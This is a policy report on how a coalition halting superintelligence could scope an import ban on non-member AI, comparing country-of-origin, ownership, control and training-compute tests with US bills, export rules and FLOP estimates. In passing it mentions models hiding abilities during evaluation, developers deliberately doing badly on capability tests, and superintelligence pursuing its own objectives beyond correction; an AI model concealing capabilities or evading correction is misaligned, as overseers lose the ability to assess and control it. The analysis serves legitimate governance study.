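# Scoping a ban on foreign AI: country of origin, training compute, capability or verified halt obligations

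## What the ban is for and what its scope has to settle

A ban on foreign AI closes a market to AI from abroad. In the version that some writers on AI treaties have proposed, a coalition of states agrees to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, and shuts out AI from non-members, the states that have not agreed to this. A non-member could be a small country with one data centre, or it could be the United States or China. The scope of the ban is the part of its text that sets which AI, developers and products it covers.

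As of December 2026, no such coalition exists. A drafter has to work from published treaty proposals, AI laws and export rules that governments have tried, and import bans in other fields. Proposals show what their writers want, while laws have usually been tested by lawyers looking for ways around them.

### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as encoding a system's core intelligence. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Engineers grow such systems out of enormous piles of data, as Miotti (2026) puts it in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line. In training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts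 the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process many times.

Developers train models in their data centres before release. Use comes afterwards, can happen anywhere, and costs a minute fraction of the training bill for each answer. This difference matters a good deal for an import ban, because the ban restricts only use. The training that the coalition fears takes place in a non-member's territory, where the coalition's market regulators have no authority, so they can only refuse the product.

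With a hosted service, the model stays on the provider's computers and customers send requests over the internet, so the provider can cut off a user or a whole country at any time. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Once that happens, there is no seller to order off the market, and copies already inside the coalition keep working. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, an article from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

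Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to a law-firm summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take that chip about 3,000 years, or 10,000 such chips nearly four months. But compute is only a stand-in for ability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a fixed cap on compute.

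### Why halt superintelligence and leave other AI alone

The case for a halt starts from how little developers understand their own models. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models. The argument is that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and nobody could correct it. Competition makes this worse, since a developer that slows down alone loses its place to another. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement asking for a prohibition until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports the institute's finding that 64% of Americans think developers should hold off until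 they can show superintelligence to be safe and controllable. It also relays a sceptical reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which noted that shortly after the statement the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to halt all AI. A program that reads X-rays helps patients and cannot plan against its operators. The fullest published draft of a halt agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. Even that draft allows AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

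So a ban has to distinguish dangerous AI from the rest, and the definitions of superintelligence don't help with that at a border. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* defines it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Refusing an import licence to a product that already met the second definition would probably be too late. The draft treaty therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An import ban also needs a substitute test, which could be based on where the AI comes from, how much compute went into it, how well it performs, or whether its developer has halted.

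### The middle-powers proposal

People at ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote the most developed plan for a coalition that starts without the superpowers, and they address it to middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) warns that scholars of international relations have never agreed on what "middle power" means. Here it roughly means a state with some economic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI.

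Under the proposal, the agreement would take effect once its signatories account for at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. These thresholds are meant to be high enough to put real pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without one. They also spare early signatories from making heavy sacrifices, or provoking anyone, while the group is still too weak to gain by it. Members would then control exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of AI from them. As a state pursues more dangerous research outside the verification system, members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The pressure is expected to grow with membership, until each superpower sees more to gain from joining against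 its rival than from racing it.

In their published summary, the import side of all this comes down to one phrase: "import restrictions on AI services from non-members". The authors cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for their trade measures. As a statement of intent the phrase is clear enough, but an official could not enforce it as it stands:

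- "Restrictions" could mean a ban, a licence or a tariff.
- "AI services" plainly takes in a hosted chatbot. It is much less plain whether it takes in a downloaded file of weights, or a dishwasher with a small model inside.
- "From" could refer to the place of training, the developer's headquarters or the location of the server.

The last of these matters. In an essay on states that stay outside its own agreement, MIRI writes of AI services "developed in" such states. A model trained inside the coalition and hosted on a non-member's servers would arguably fall under the first wording but not under "developed in". The summary also sets no compute or capability threshold for imports, and its import restriction depends on membership, whereas the escalating penalties depend on conduct. Read literally, the summary applies the same import rule to a non-member that trains nothing dangerous as to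 one racing for superintelligence.

How much that matters depends on who has joined. A coalition that has only just met the 20% mark could have four-fifths of the world economy outside it, including both superpowers and nearly all of the most advanced AI. A ban on all foreign AI would then cut members off from most of the AI they use. MIRI's draft instead has the United States and China as founding members, so the same ban would deprive members of very little.

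The proposal's sharpest critic is the policy writer Anton Leicht. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he credits the proposal's authors with an honest account of what it would take for middle powers to affect development in the United States and China, but argues that the account shows it cannot be done. He objects that members could not withdraw gradually, that each would stand to gain a lot by defecting, and that governments with very different politics would all have to accept the bargain. One of the proposal's authors has conceded part of this, saying that the first version has no good answer if the United States presses members one at a time, beyond the idea of heavy penalties for defectors. Leicht's objection concerns the whole package more than the import clause, but it gives drafters a reason to keep the clause narrow, since each useful product the ban removes makes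 defection a little more tempting.

Not all supporters of a halt mention an import ban. Miotti, for example, lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as measures treaty members could use to deal with non-members.

### Three aims that pull apart

MIRI's essay contains three separate answers to what an import ban would add to those. This report calls the answers exclusion, pressure and protection.

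Exclusion means keeping dangerous AI out of the coalition. A non-member may produce a model more capable than anything on sale there, and its use in the coalition would be correspondingly more dangerous. A model can pose this danger well short of superintelligence. Miotti recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. But exclusion would not protect members if a non-member built a superintelligence, because everyone would be at risk whether or not it was for sale in their country.

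Pressure means making it costly to stay outside. MIRI calls import bans a straightforward stick for this purpose. Lost sales leave a developer with less money for its next training run and give its government a reason to reconsider. The strength of this pressure depends on how much revenue is at stake and on timing. The middle-powers proposal acknowledges that even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower once it believes superintelligence is within reach.

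Protection concerns the coalition's own firms, which would be under halt obligations, binding duties not to train or research AI beyond the coalition's limits, and would pay for the associated monitoring. A foreign rival without those costs can undercut them, and MIRI expects firms that lose business this way to lobby their governments against joining. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that a developer can generally get round a local prohibition by moving elsewhere. An open market would let it sell back into the country it had left. Protection is also the aim most open to abuse, because plenty of firms would like to see their foreign competitors shut out for reasons unrelated to extinction.

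The possible criteria for the ban can give very different results for a single product. Suppose a laboratory in a non-member country sells a phone app that translates menus and road signs using a small, harmless model. The same laboratory also trains models far larger than the coalition's limits allow.

A drafter who cares only about exclusion would admit the app and refuse the large models. One who wants to put pressure on the laboratory would refuse the app as well, because its sales help pay for the next large model. If the target is the laboratory's government, the drafter would refuse translation apps from every firm in the country, including firms that have never trained a large model. A drafter who wants to protect coalition firms would look at how the app was made. If the laboratory trained the small model on the output of its large one, the drafter would refuse the app even if it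 is harmless, because a coalition firm that kept to the halt could not have done the same. If the laboratory used only methods open to everyone, there is no unfair advantage to correct.

Suppose the laboratory stops, and inspectors confirm it. The pressure has worked, and the coalition should reopen its market, or nobody else will bother to follow. But the large model the laboratory finished last year is as dangerous as before, so exclusion still requires keeping that model out. The app also keeps any head start it gained. A ban with a single on-off condition cannot serve all of these purposes.

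### What a test can attach to

Every scope rests on some test, and the test can concern the model, the developer or the state.

A test on the model depends on the model's properties, regardless of who made it or where. The coalition might set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which the rule applies, or a capability threshold, which uses a level of measured performance instead. A test on the developer depends on the developer's conduct. The main one would be verified halt status, a finding from inspection or monitoring that a developer is keeping its halt obligations. A test on the state depends on whether the country has joined. To apply it, officials also need an origin test, a rule for deciding whether a given piece of AI counts as coming from a non-member. The categories overlap a little, because inspectors could make a finding of verified halt status for a whole state, which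 would then cover every developer there.

The United States has already combined two of these in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the rule sorted countries into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, embargoed countries such as China and Russia, and a large middle category subject to limits. For model weights, the rule also set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even above that threshold. The rule provides little experience to draw on, because the government issued it in January 2025 and had rescinded it by May, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

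Officials usually encounter AI as a product, and to apply any of the tests they must trace that product back to a model. For example, a bank inside the coalition may buy customer-service software from a local company. The software sends each question to a model run by a second company, which built it by altering an open-weight model from a non-member. For a test on the developer, officials must also decide whether the model's maker is the second company or the one whose weights it altered. For a test on the state, they must then assign that maker to a country.

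### Four yardsticks

Finke asked which conditions should allow a halt agreement to relax, and graded each one on accuracy, verifiability, respect for sovereignty and precedent. Finke warned that accuracy generally comes at the expense of verifiability. Choosing the scope of a ban involves much the same tension, as four criteria show.

**Danger covered** is the share of dangerous AI that the scope catches in practice. Loopholes lower this share, and so do dangerous models that fall outside the test, such as a very capable model trained with little compute.

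**Evidence needed to enforce** covers what officials must know, who holds that information and whether the holder has any reason to hand it over. A company's registered address is public, but its training records are on its own servers in another country. Aguirre asks for definitions of prohibited development that are as crisp as possible, and for practical verification and enforcement. A scope can easily be crisply defined but impractical to verify or enforce.

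**Collateral damage** is the loss of AI or ordinary software that poses none of the danger the ban is aimed at. Missing evidence can cause it. In 2026, for example, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and from Fable 5, a scaled-back version released to the public. Miotti reports that Anthropic had to disable both models. Presumably it had no quick way to establish every user's nationality, so users the rule did not cover lost access too.

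Losing a model that is both dangerous and useful is a different kind of loss because the coalition would be choosing it, but it may still be large. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a dilemma in which states that adopt American or Chinese systems become dependent on them, while states that hold back may fall behind economically and militarily. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) stresses the dependence, which would expose a country's economy and politics to decisions made elsewhere. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, accepts the risk of coercion but still concludes that middle powers should secure several import deals for the best models, alongside weaker models of their own. On that view, even a ban with no collateral damage could be a mistake for its members.

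**Incentives for outsiders** depend on which way back into the market is easiest. The coalition wants it to be a halt its inspectors can confirm. Depending on the scope, an outside developer might find it easier to move its headquarters, train just under the compute threshold, deliberately do badly on a capability test, or publish its weights and let someone else sell the product.

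## Drafting the ban by country of origin

An origin test needs a list of countries and a rule for deciding which country each AI system comes from. The list is easy for the coalition to write, because it includes every non-member. The rule is harder, because an AI company can be registered in one country and have its owners in a second, its computers in a third and its engineers in all three.

The existing texts closest to a country-of-origin ban are American rules against Chinese technology, drafted by Congress and the Commerce Department. A few are in force, but most are still bills. Their drafters worried about spying, sabotage and dependence on a rival, so little in these texts depends on how capable a model is. A coalition can use them mainly for their definitions.

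### Definitions in American bills and laws

The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters, contains the fullest ownership test. A council of federal purchasing officials would list AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", and agencies would then consider removing it from their systems. The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the four countries named in an existing defence law. A "foreign adversary entity" is any of these:

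- one of the four countries itself;
- a foreign person or company with its domicile, headquarters or principal place of business there, or organised under that country's laws;
- an entity in which such persons, alone or in combination, directly or indirectly own at least 20%;
- anyone subject to the direction or control of any of the above.

Despite its name, the bill covers only federal agencies, and they may keep listed AI for research, testing, counterterrorism or mission-critical work. An owner can get a product off the list by certifying that it does not come from an adversary and convincing the council. The bill also has a drafting flaw: its definitions apply only to the section on removal, while the section that creates the list refers to a "foreign adversary" and never to an adversary entity. Read narrowly, the list would cover only AI made by a government and would leave out AI made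 by a private Chinese laboratory. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), still showed the House version in committee in mid-2026. Much the same text was also filed as an amendment with the House Rules Committee in 2025. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Senator Josh Hawley's bill comes closer to what the coalition would need, because it bans imports and binds private buyers. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would prohibit the import of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in" China, starting 180 days after enactment. This clause applies regardless of ownership, so it would probably not cover a model that a Chinese company trained in Singapore, but it would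 cover one that an American company trained in Beijing. The bill also defines a Chinese "entity of concern" by registration, headquarters, principal place of business or the stock exchange where its shares mainly trade, but uses the term only for separate bans on joint research and investment.

The bill defines AI broadly, including any automated system that "uses computation as whole or part of a system to determine outcomes". Read literally, this includes a thermostat. The technology the bill covers includes hard drives, memory chips and operating systems made for running AI. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 29 January 2025, and it has not become law.

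Congress has enacted a much narrower ban. Section 1532 of the annual defence act, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, along with any "successor" AI. The ban also covers AI from entities that High Flyer funds or supports, or in which it has a 20% stake. Contractors may not use the barred AI in Pentagon work. The same act stops intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

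For other AI companies, the defence secretary only has to consider a ban. The section covers companies on certain government watch lists, companies domiciled in one of the four countries, and companies under "unmitigated foreign ownership, control, or influence". The word "unmitigated" allows some foreign-owned companies to avoid the section. Under American industrial-security practice, a foreign-owned supplier can often keep its contracts by handing sensitive decisions to government-approved directors.

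If a ban names companies, officials don't need a test to decide which developers it covers, but the list dates quickly. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten developers, including Alibaba, Huawei and Moonshot AI. The bill also covers "derivative models", meaning models substantially derived from the restricted ones. A developer can derive a model by training the original further, training a new model on its output (distillation), storing its weights less precisely, or merging it with another model. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's.

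The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, shows what an origin test looks like when it binds a whole consumer market. It bans cars in two ways:

- **By component.** Nobody may import or sell a passenger car if certain parts come from a supplier "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" China or Russia. The parts are the hardware and software that link the car to outside networks, and the software that drives it.
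- **By ownership.** A carmaker with such ties may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if it builds them in an American factory with parts from elsewhere.

Carmakers and importers have to file declarations that they comply, so they do much of the work of tracing suppliers. The rule exempts open-source software unless someone has modified it for proprietary use without sharing the result. If a coalition copied that exemption, its ban would not cover most open-weight models.

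Component bans are spreading. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the same 2027 defence bill, would keep "connected vehicles of concern" off military sites. AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group introduced a bill in September 2026 to keep Chinese-made optical transceivers, which move data through AI data centres, out of sensitive government systems. A transceiver is made in a definite place, but a component test for AI would have to treat the model as the component and then establish where it came from.

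### What each criterion catches and misses

**Place of incorporation** is the easiest criterion to check, since an official can look it up in a company register. But a laboratory in a non-member country can register a subsidiary inside the coalition and sell through it. The American texts therefore add headquarters and principal place of business, which are harder to fake but harder to establish, because someone has to find out where the managers work.

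A test based on **ownership share** covers the subsidiary, but the American bills don't specify how to calculate indirect ownership. Suppose a fund in a non-member country owns 40% of a holding company, which owns 40% of an AI developer. Multiplying the shares gives the fund 16% of the developer, below a 20% threshold. If the holding company counts as foreign because of the fund's stake, the developer is 40% foreign-owned, above the threshold. The text of the ban should state which method applies.

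The 20% ownership threshold causes a bigger problem for a coalition than for the United States. The American bill counts investors from four countries. A coalition that barely met the middle-powers proposal's entry condition would count investors from perhaps four-fifths of the world economy, and many of its own listed companies would probably fail the test. The coalition could instead raise the threshold to a majority stake, or count only shares held by non-member governments and AI developers.

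A test based on **control** covers cases where the share register doesn't show who controls a company. Founders can keep most of the votes with a small part of the shares, and a lender can hold a veto over big decisions. To find these cases, officials have to read contracts and voting agreements, which takes time and which the company may resist. Two officials could reasonably disagree about who controls the same company.

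**Subjection to a government's direction** is the test closest to what American officials fear from China, whose intelligence law obliges citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. It can cover a company with no foreign owner. But the evidence is poor because governments seldom publish their instructions to companies. If the test covers any company that a government could give orders to, it covers nearly every company in that country and adds little to tests based on incorporation and headquarters.

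**Place of training** best fits the coalition's purpose, which is to stop training. It covers companies from member countries that train abroad to avoid inspection. But a developer may train a model in one country and refine it in another, and the weights file does not reveal where either happened, so officials would depend on records from the developer or the data centre. The drafter also has to specify how much of the work must take place in a non-member country before the model counts as foreign.

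**Nationality of staff** is the weakest criterion. AI laboratories everywhere employ people from many countries, and a person's nationality reveals little about who gives them orders. The connected-vehicle rule does not treat a product as Chinese or Russian solely because of its engineers' citizenship. Hawley's research ban reaches Chinese nationals only when they work for or on behalf of a Chinese entity of concern. Another reason to leave nationality out is that a coalition should want engineers to quit laboratories racing towards superintelligence and work for its own companies.

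### A company with ties to three countries

Suppose two founders started a company in country A, which is outside the coalition, and later registered it in country B, a member, where it now has its head office. The founders still live in A and own 30% of the shares, which carry 60% of the votes. A fund belonging to A's government owns another 10%, and investors in B own the rest. Half of the engineers are citizens of A. The company trains its models in a rented data centre in country C, which is also outside the coalition but has no large AI developers of its own.

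| Test | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation or head office | Both are in B | Admitted |
| Ownership, 20% line | Founders and fund own 40% | Barred |
| Ownership, majority line | Founders and fund own 40% | Admitted |
| Control | Founders in A cast 60% of the votes | Barred |
| Government direction | Whether A's government instructs the founders or the company | Probably impossible to prove |
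| Training in any non-member | C has not joined | Barred |
| Training in a short list of named states | C is not on the list | Admitted |
| Nationality of staff | Half the engineers are citizens of A | Depends on the share the drafter picks |

If the founders moved to B, the company would pass the 20% line and the control test, although the model would be the same.

Registration in B has some value for the coalition, because it gives B's authorities the legal power to demand the company's records and impose fines. If B's halt obligations also apply to its companies abroad, and C lets inspectors into the data centre, the coalition can check what the company is training and has little reason to bar it. If either condition is not met, the company can train whatever it likes in C and sell the result in B as a domestic product.

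The American texts mostly join their criteria with "or", so a single foreign tie is enough. A coalition that did the same would bar the company in the example. That is defensible as a starting presumption if the company can rebut it. The certification procedure in the No Adversarial AI Act is a partial model, but it lets an owner contest only where the AI comes from. The company would instead want to prove that inspectors can see its training.

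### Why Washington has stopped short of a general ban

American officials have had wider measures in front of them for some time. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews account of reporting by Axios, lists several from 2025:

- The Commerce Department examined putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to trade restrictions.
- Security agencies considered public warnings about Chinese models.
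- A proposed executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models liable if someone compromised them.
- Commerce officials circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models.

None of these went forward, because other officials feared they would harm innovation. By July 2026 several of those officials had left, and the success of Moonshot AI's Kimi model had revived the discussion. But the administration still leaned towards procurement rules, threats of listing and public warnings, an approach that one source called "slower and more durable" than a ban.

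The Entity List mainly restricts exports, by stopping American companies from supplying a listed party without a licence. ChinaTechNews therefore seems to overstate the effect of a listing when it describes one as effectively blocking American access to a laboratory's technology. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, is already on the list, yet the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes Zhipu's newest open-weight model as publicly available. Listing might deter some business users, and it could cut a laboratory off from American chips and cloud services, but it doesn't keep a downloadable model out of the country. Zhou found that, as of October, the government had not listed any developer in response to the complaints about distillation.

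A bill that advanced in Congress in early September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 1 October two representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using or buying the models of "foreign entities of concern". Zhou points out that the act also covers software built on such models, so an American company could lose government customers because its product contains one.

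In November, Reuters reported, in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. One target would be Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The plan was meant to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Two days later, the House committees published their report, whose first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which models are running where.

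Price probably explains most of this restraint. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. The statement that accompanied the findings, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes the worry that American companies have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A general ban would force them to use the American models and pay the higher price. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, also objects on competition grounds. Sacks thinks the leading closed laboratories are already a duopoly by revenue and want the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. Zhou reports that Sacks has also suggested that the laboratories' own defences against distillation reduce the need for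 government action.

A coalition of middle powers would face the same difficulties with weaker domestic alternatives. The United States has the strongest AI companies, and its officials still judged the drawbacks of banning one country's models too great. Members without such companies would give up more and have more to fear from angering Beijing. But American officials were weighing those drawbacks against the risks of dependence and hacking. A coalition that believes superintelligence could kill everyone might accept much greater drawbacks.

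### What speaks for origin, and what speaks against it

A ban by country of origin is quick to introduce because nobody has to agree on a benchmark first. The Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek took effect within 30 days. Delay can be expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that another House committee warned about the Chinese network suppliers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. An origin test would let a coalition act in its first weeks, before more of its economy comes to rely on non-member AI.

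An origin test also works when a model hides an ability during evaluation, because the test depends on who developed the model. The House committees found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

A model's country of origin is easy to establish from company records when the model is a hosted service or is sold under its developer's name. It is much harder to establish for open-weight models, because a company can rename its altered copy and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. After a seven-month investigation that included document requests and company briefings, the House committees concluded that much of the use of Chinese models in America is hard to track. A derivative clause like the one in the Senate's defence bill settles the legal position of altered copies, but officials still have to find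 them.

The case against a ban by country of origin is that it would misclassify some systems. It would block a crop-disease app from a small non-member country with no large data centre, along with every other harmless program made there. It would also allow anything made in a member country. Halt obligations should limit what members train after joining, but the models they finished earlier would stay on sale.

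According to the House committees' report, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits, working programs for breaking into computers, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back five months earlier. If the United States had joined the coalition and China had not, an origin test would bar Zhipu's model and admit Mythos Preview, and it would do the opposite if China had joined and the United States had not. Zhipu's weights are also public, so someone can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. An origin test ignores this difference too, though it matters for safety.

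Country of origin is a poor way to decide which AI to exclude, but a better way to put pressure on governments. If every AI company in a non-member country loses access to members' markets, including those that make only translation apps, all of them have a reason to want their government to join. But such a broad ban may be hard to defend under trade rules against discrimination, and it treats a developer that has halted the same as one that hasn't.

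### When the non-member is the United States

American drafters wrote their tests with China in mind, and a coalition that applied them to the United States could ban some of its own members' companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and belongs to Alphabet, an American company. If Britain were a member, a headquarters test would treat DeepMind as domestic, but an ownership test would ban it, even though it is one of Britain's most important AI laboratories. Start-ups from many countries register in Delaware because American investors prefer it, so an incorporation test would ban some start-ups from member countries. A 20% ownership threshold would cover others that had raised money from Californian venture funds.

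The direction test would also fit American AI companies. The US government showed that it can tell these companies whom to serve when it ordered foreign nationals barred from Mythos and Fable 5.

Derivative clauses would reach further than their drafters intended. Under such a clause, a model distilled from an American one would count as American, wherever its developer is based. The House committees say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the coalition included China but not the United States, the clause could therefore bar Chinese models that an ordinary ownership test would admit. Distillation would also be difficult to prove, since a developer that used fraudulent accounts to collect the training data is unlikely to have kept records that show it.

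A ban on American AI would be easier to enforce than a ban on Chinese AI, but it would disrupt businesses more. The leading American companies mostly sell hosted services to customers they can identify, and they have offices and revenue inside likely member states, so most would probably comply if a regulator ordered them to stop. Chinese open-weight models have already spread as files that no seller can recall. But businesses rely most on the American services. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", with only a limited number of Chinese ones. If companies inside the coalition have a similar mix, a ban on American AI would force them to rebuild most of what they have, rather than replace a few components as they would under a ban on Chinese AI.

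It would help to replace the American term "foreign adversary" with a rule that applies to any non-member, because few middle powers would want to call the United States hostile. Phasing the ban in would also help. The connected-vehicle rule covers software from model year 2027 but hardware only from model year 2030, to give carmakers time to find other suppliers. A coalition could bar new models from non-members immediately and set later dates for services already in use, though it would then give up some of the speed that makes an origin test attractive.

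## Setting the line by training compute

Under a compute threshold, officials compare the number of operations used to train a model with a limit written in the law, so they don't need to know who owns the developer. A crop-disease app from a small non-member country stays on sale because its model is tiny. The threshold still excludes a huge model whose maker has moved its head office into the coalition. Getting the number is difficult because anyone other than the developer usually has to estimate it.

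### Counting the operations

For language models, the usual estimate is a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token, or C ≈ 6ND. The rule appears in *Estimation*, the methods guide of Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps a large public database of AI models.

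Many recent models are mixtures of experts: engineers divide the model into many sub-networks, and only a few of them work on any one token. Only these active parameters belong in the formula. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion of them, and Kili Technology, a data company, gives its training data as 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4 × 10²⁴, which is practically the same.

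A careless definition of training compute can greatly change the estimate. Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters, the formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the law just said "parameters", an official could use the total and get 9.3 × 10²⁵, about thirty times as much. The drafter also has to decide whether later fine-tuning counts. Epoch AI records it separately from the main total, whereas California's law on frontier AI includes it. It is probably best to define training compute as the number of operations actually performed, and to use the formula only when nobody will disclose that number.

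### Five lines and the models around them

MIRI's draft agreement would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit runs above 10²⁴. It would also limit post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful product, to 10²³ FLOP. Two existing laws set higher thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. Both laws impose duties on developers above the threshold, but neither bans a model for exceeding it, so a coalition that borrowed these numbers for a ban would be using them for a different purpose.

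MIRI deliberately set its upper line low. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues argue that setting the line too high could be disastrous, while setting it too low would only mean losing some useful AI. They also expect that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP when an agreement takes effect will be more capable than one trained with the same compute today.

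MIRI wanted its thresholds to leave most household and personal use unaffected. Its draft would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, about as many as a well-funded university laboratory has. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. The lower limit for post-training makes sense because someone who starts from a finished model already benefits from all the compute used to train it.

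The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ reflects the models that existed when negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023. At that time it covered GPT-4 and very few others. California's 10²⁶ matches the reporting threshold in a US executive order from October 2023, since revoked. No publicly known model had reached that level when the order came out, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

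The table shows where some well-known models fall between these lines. The estimates come from Epoch AI, with those for older models taken from its list of the largest training runs. The table leaves out the post-training limit, which applies to only part of a model's training.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Above which line |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | ImageGPT (8.1 × 10²¹) | None |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Smallest Llama 3 (7.2 × 10²³) | MIRI, monitored |
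| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-V3 (3.4 × 10²⁴), DeepSeek-R1 (4.0 × 10²⁴), GLM-4.7 (4.4 × 10²⁴), gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10²⁴), Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴) | MIRI, prohibited |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10²⁵), GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.3 × 10²⁵), GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) | EU AI Act |
| Above 10²⁶ | Grok 3 (3.5 × 10²⁶), Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶) | California |

DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen models come from China and the others from the United States, so which of them count as foreign depends on which countries have joined. The table stops around January 2026. Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models has no compute figures for most 2026 releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

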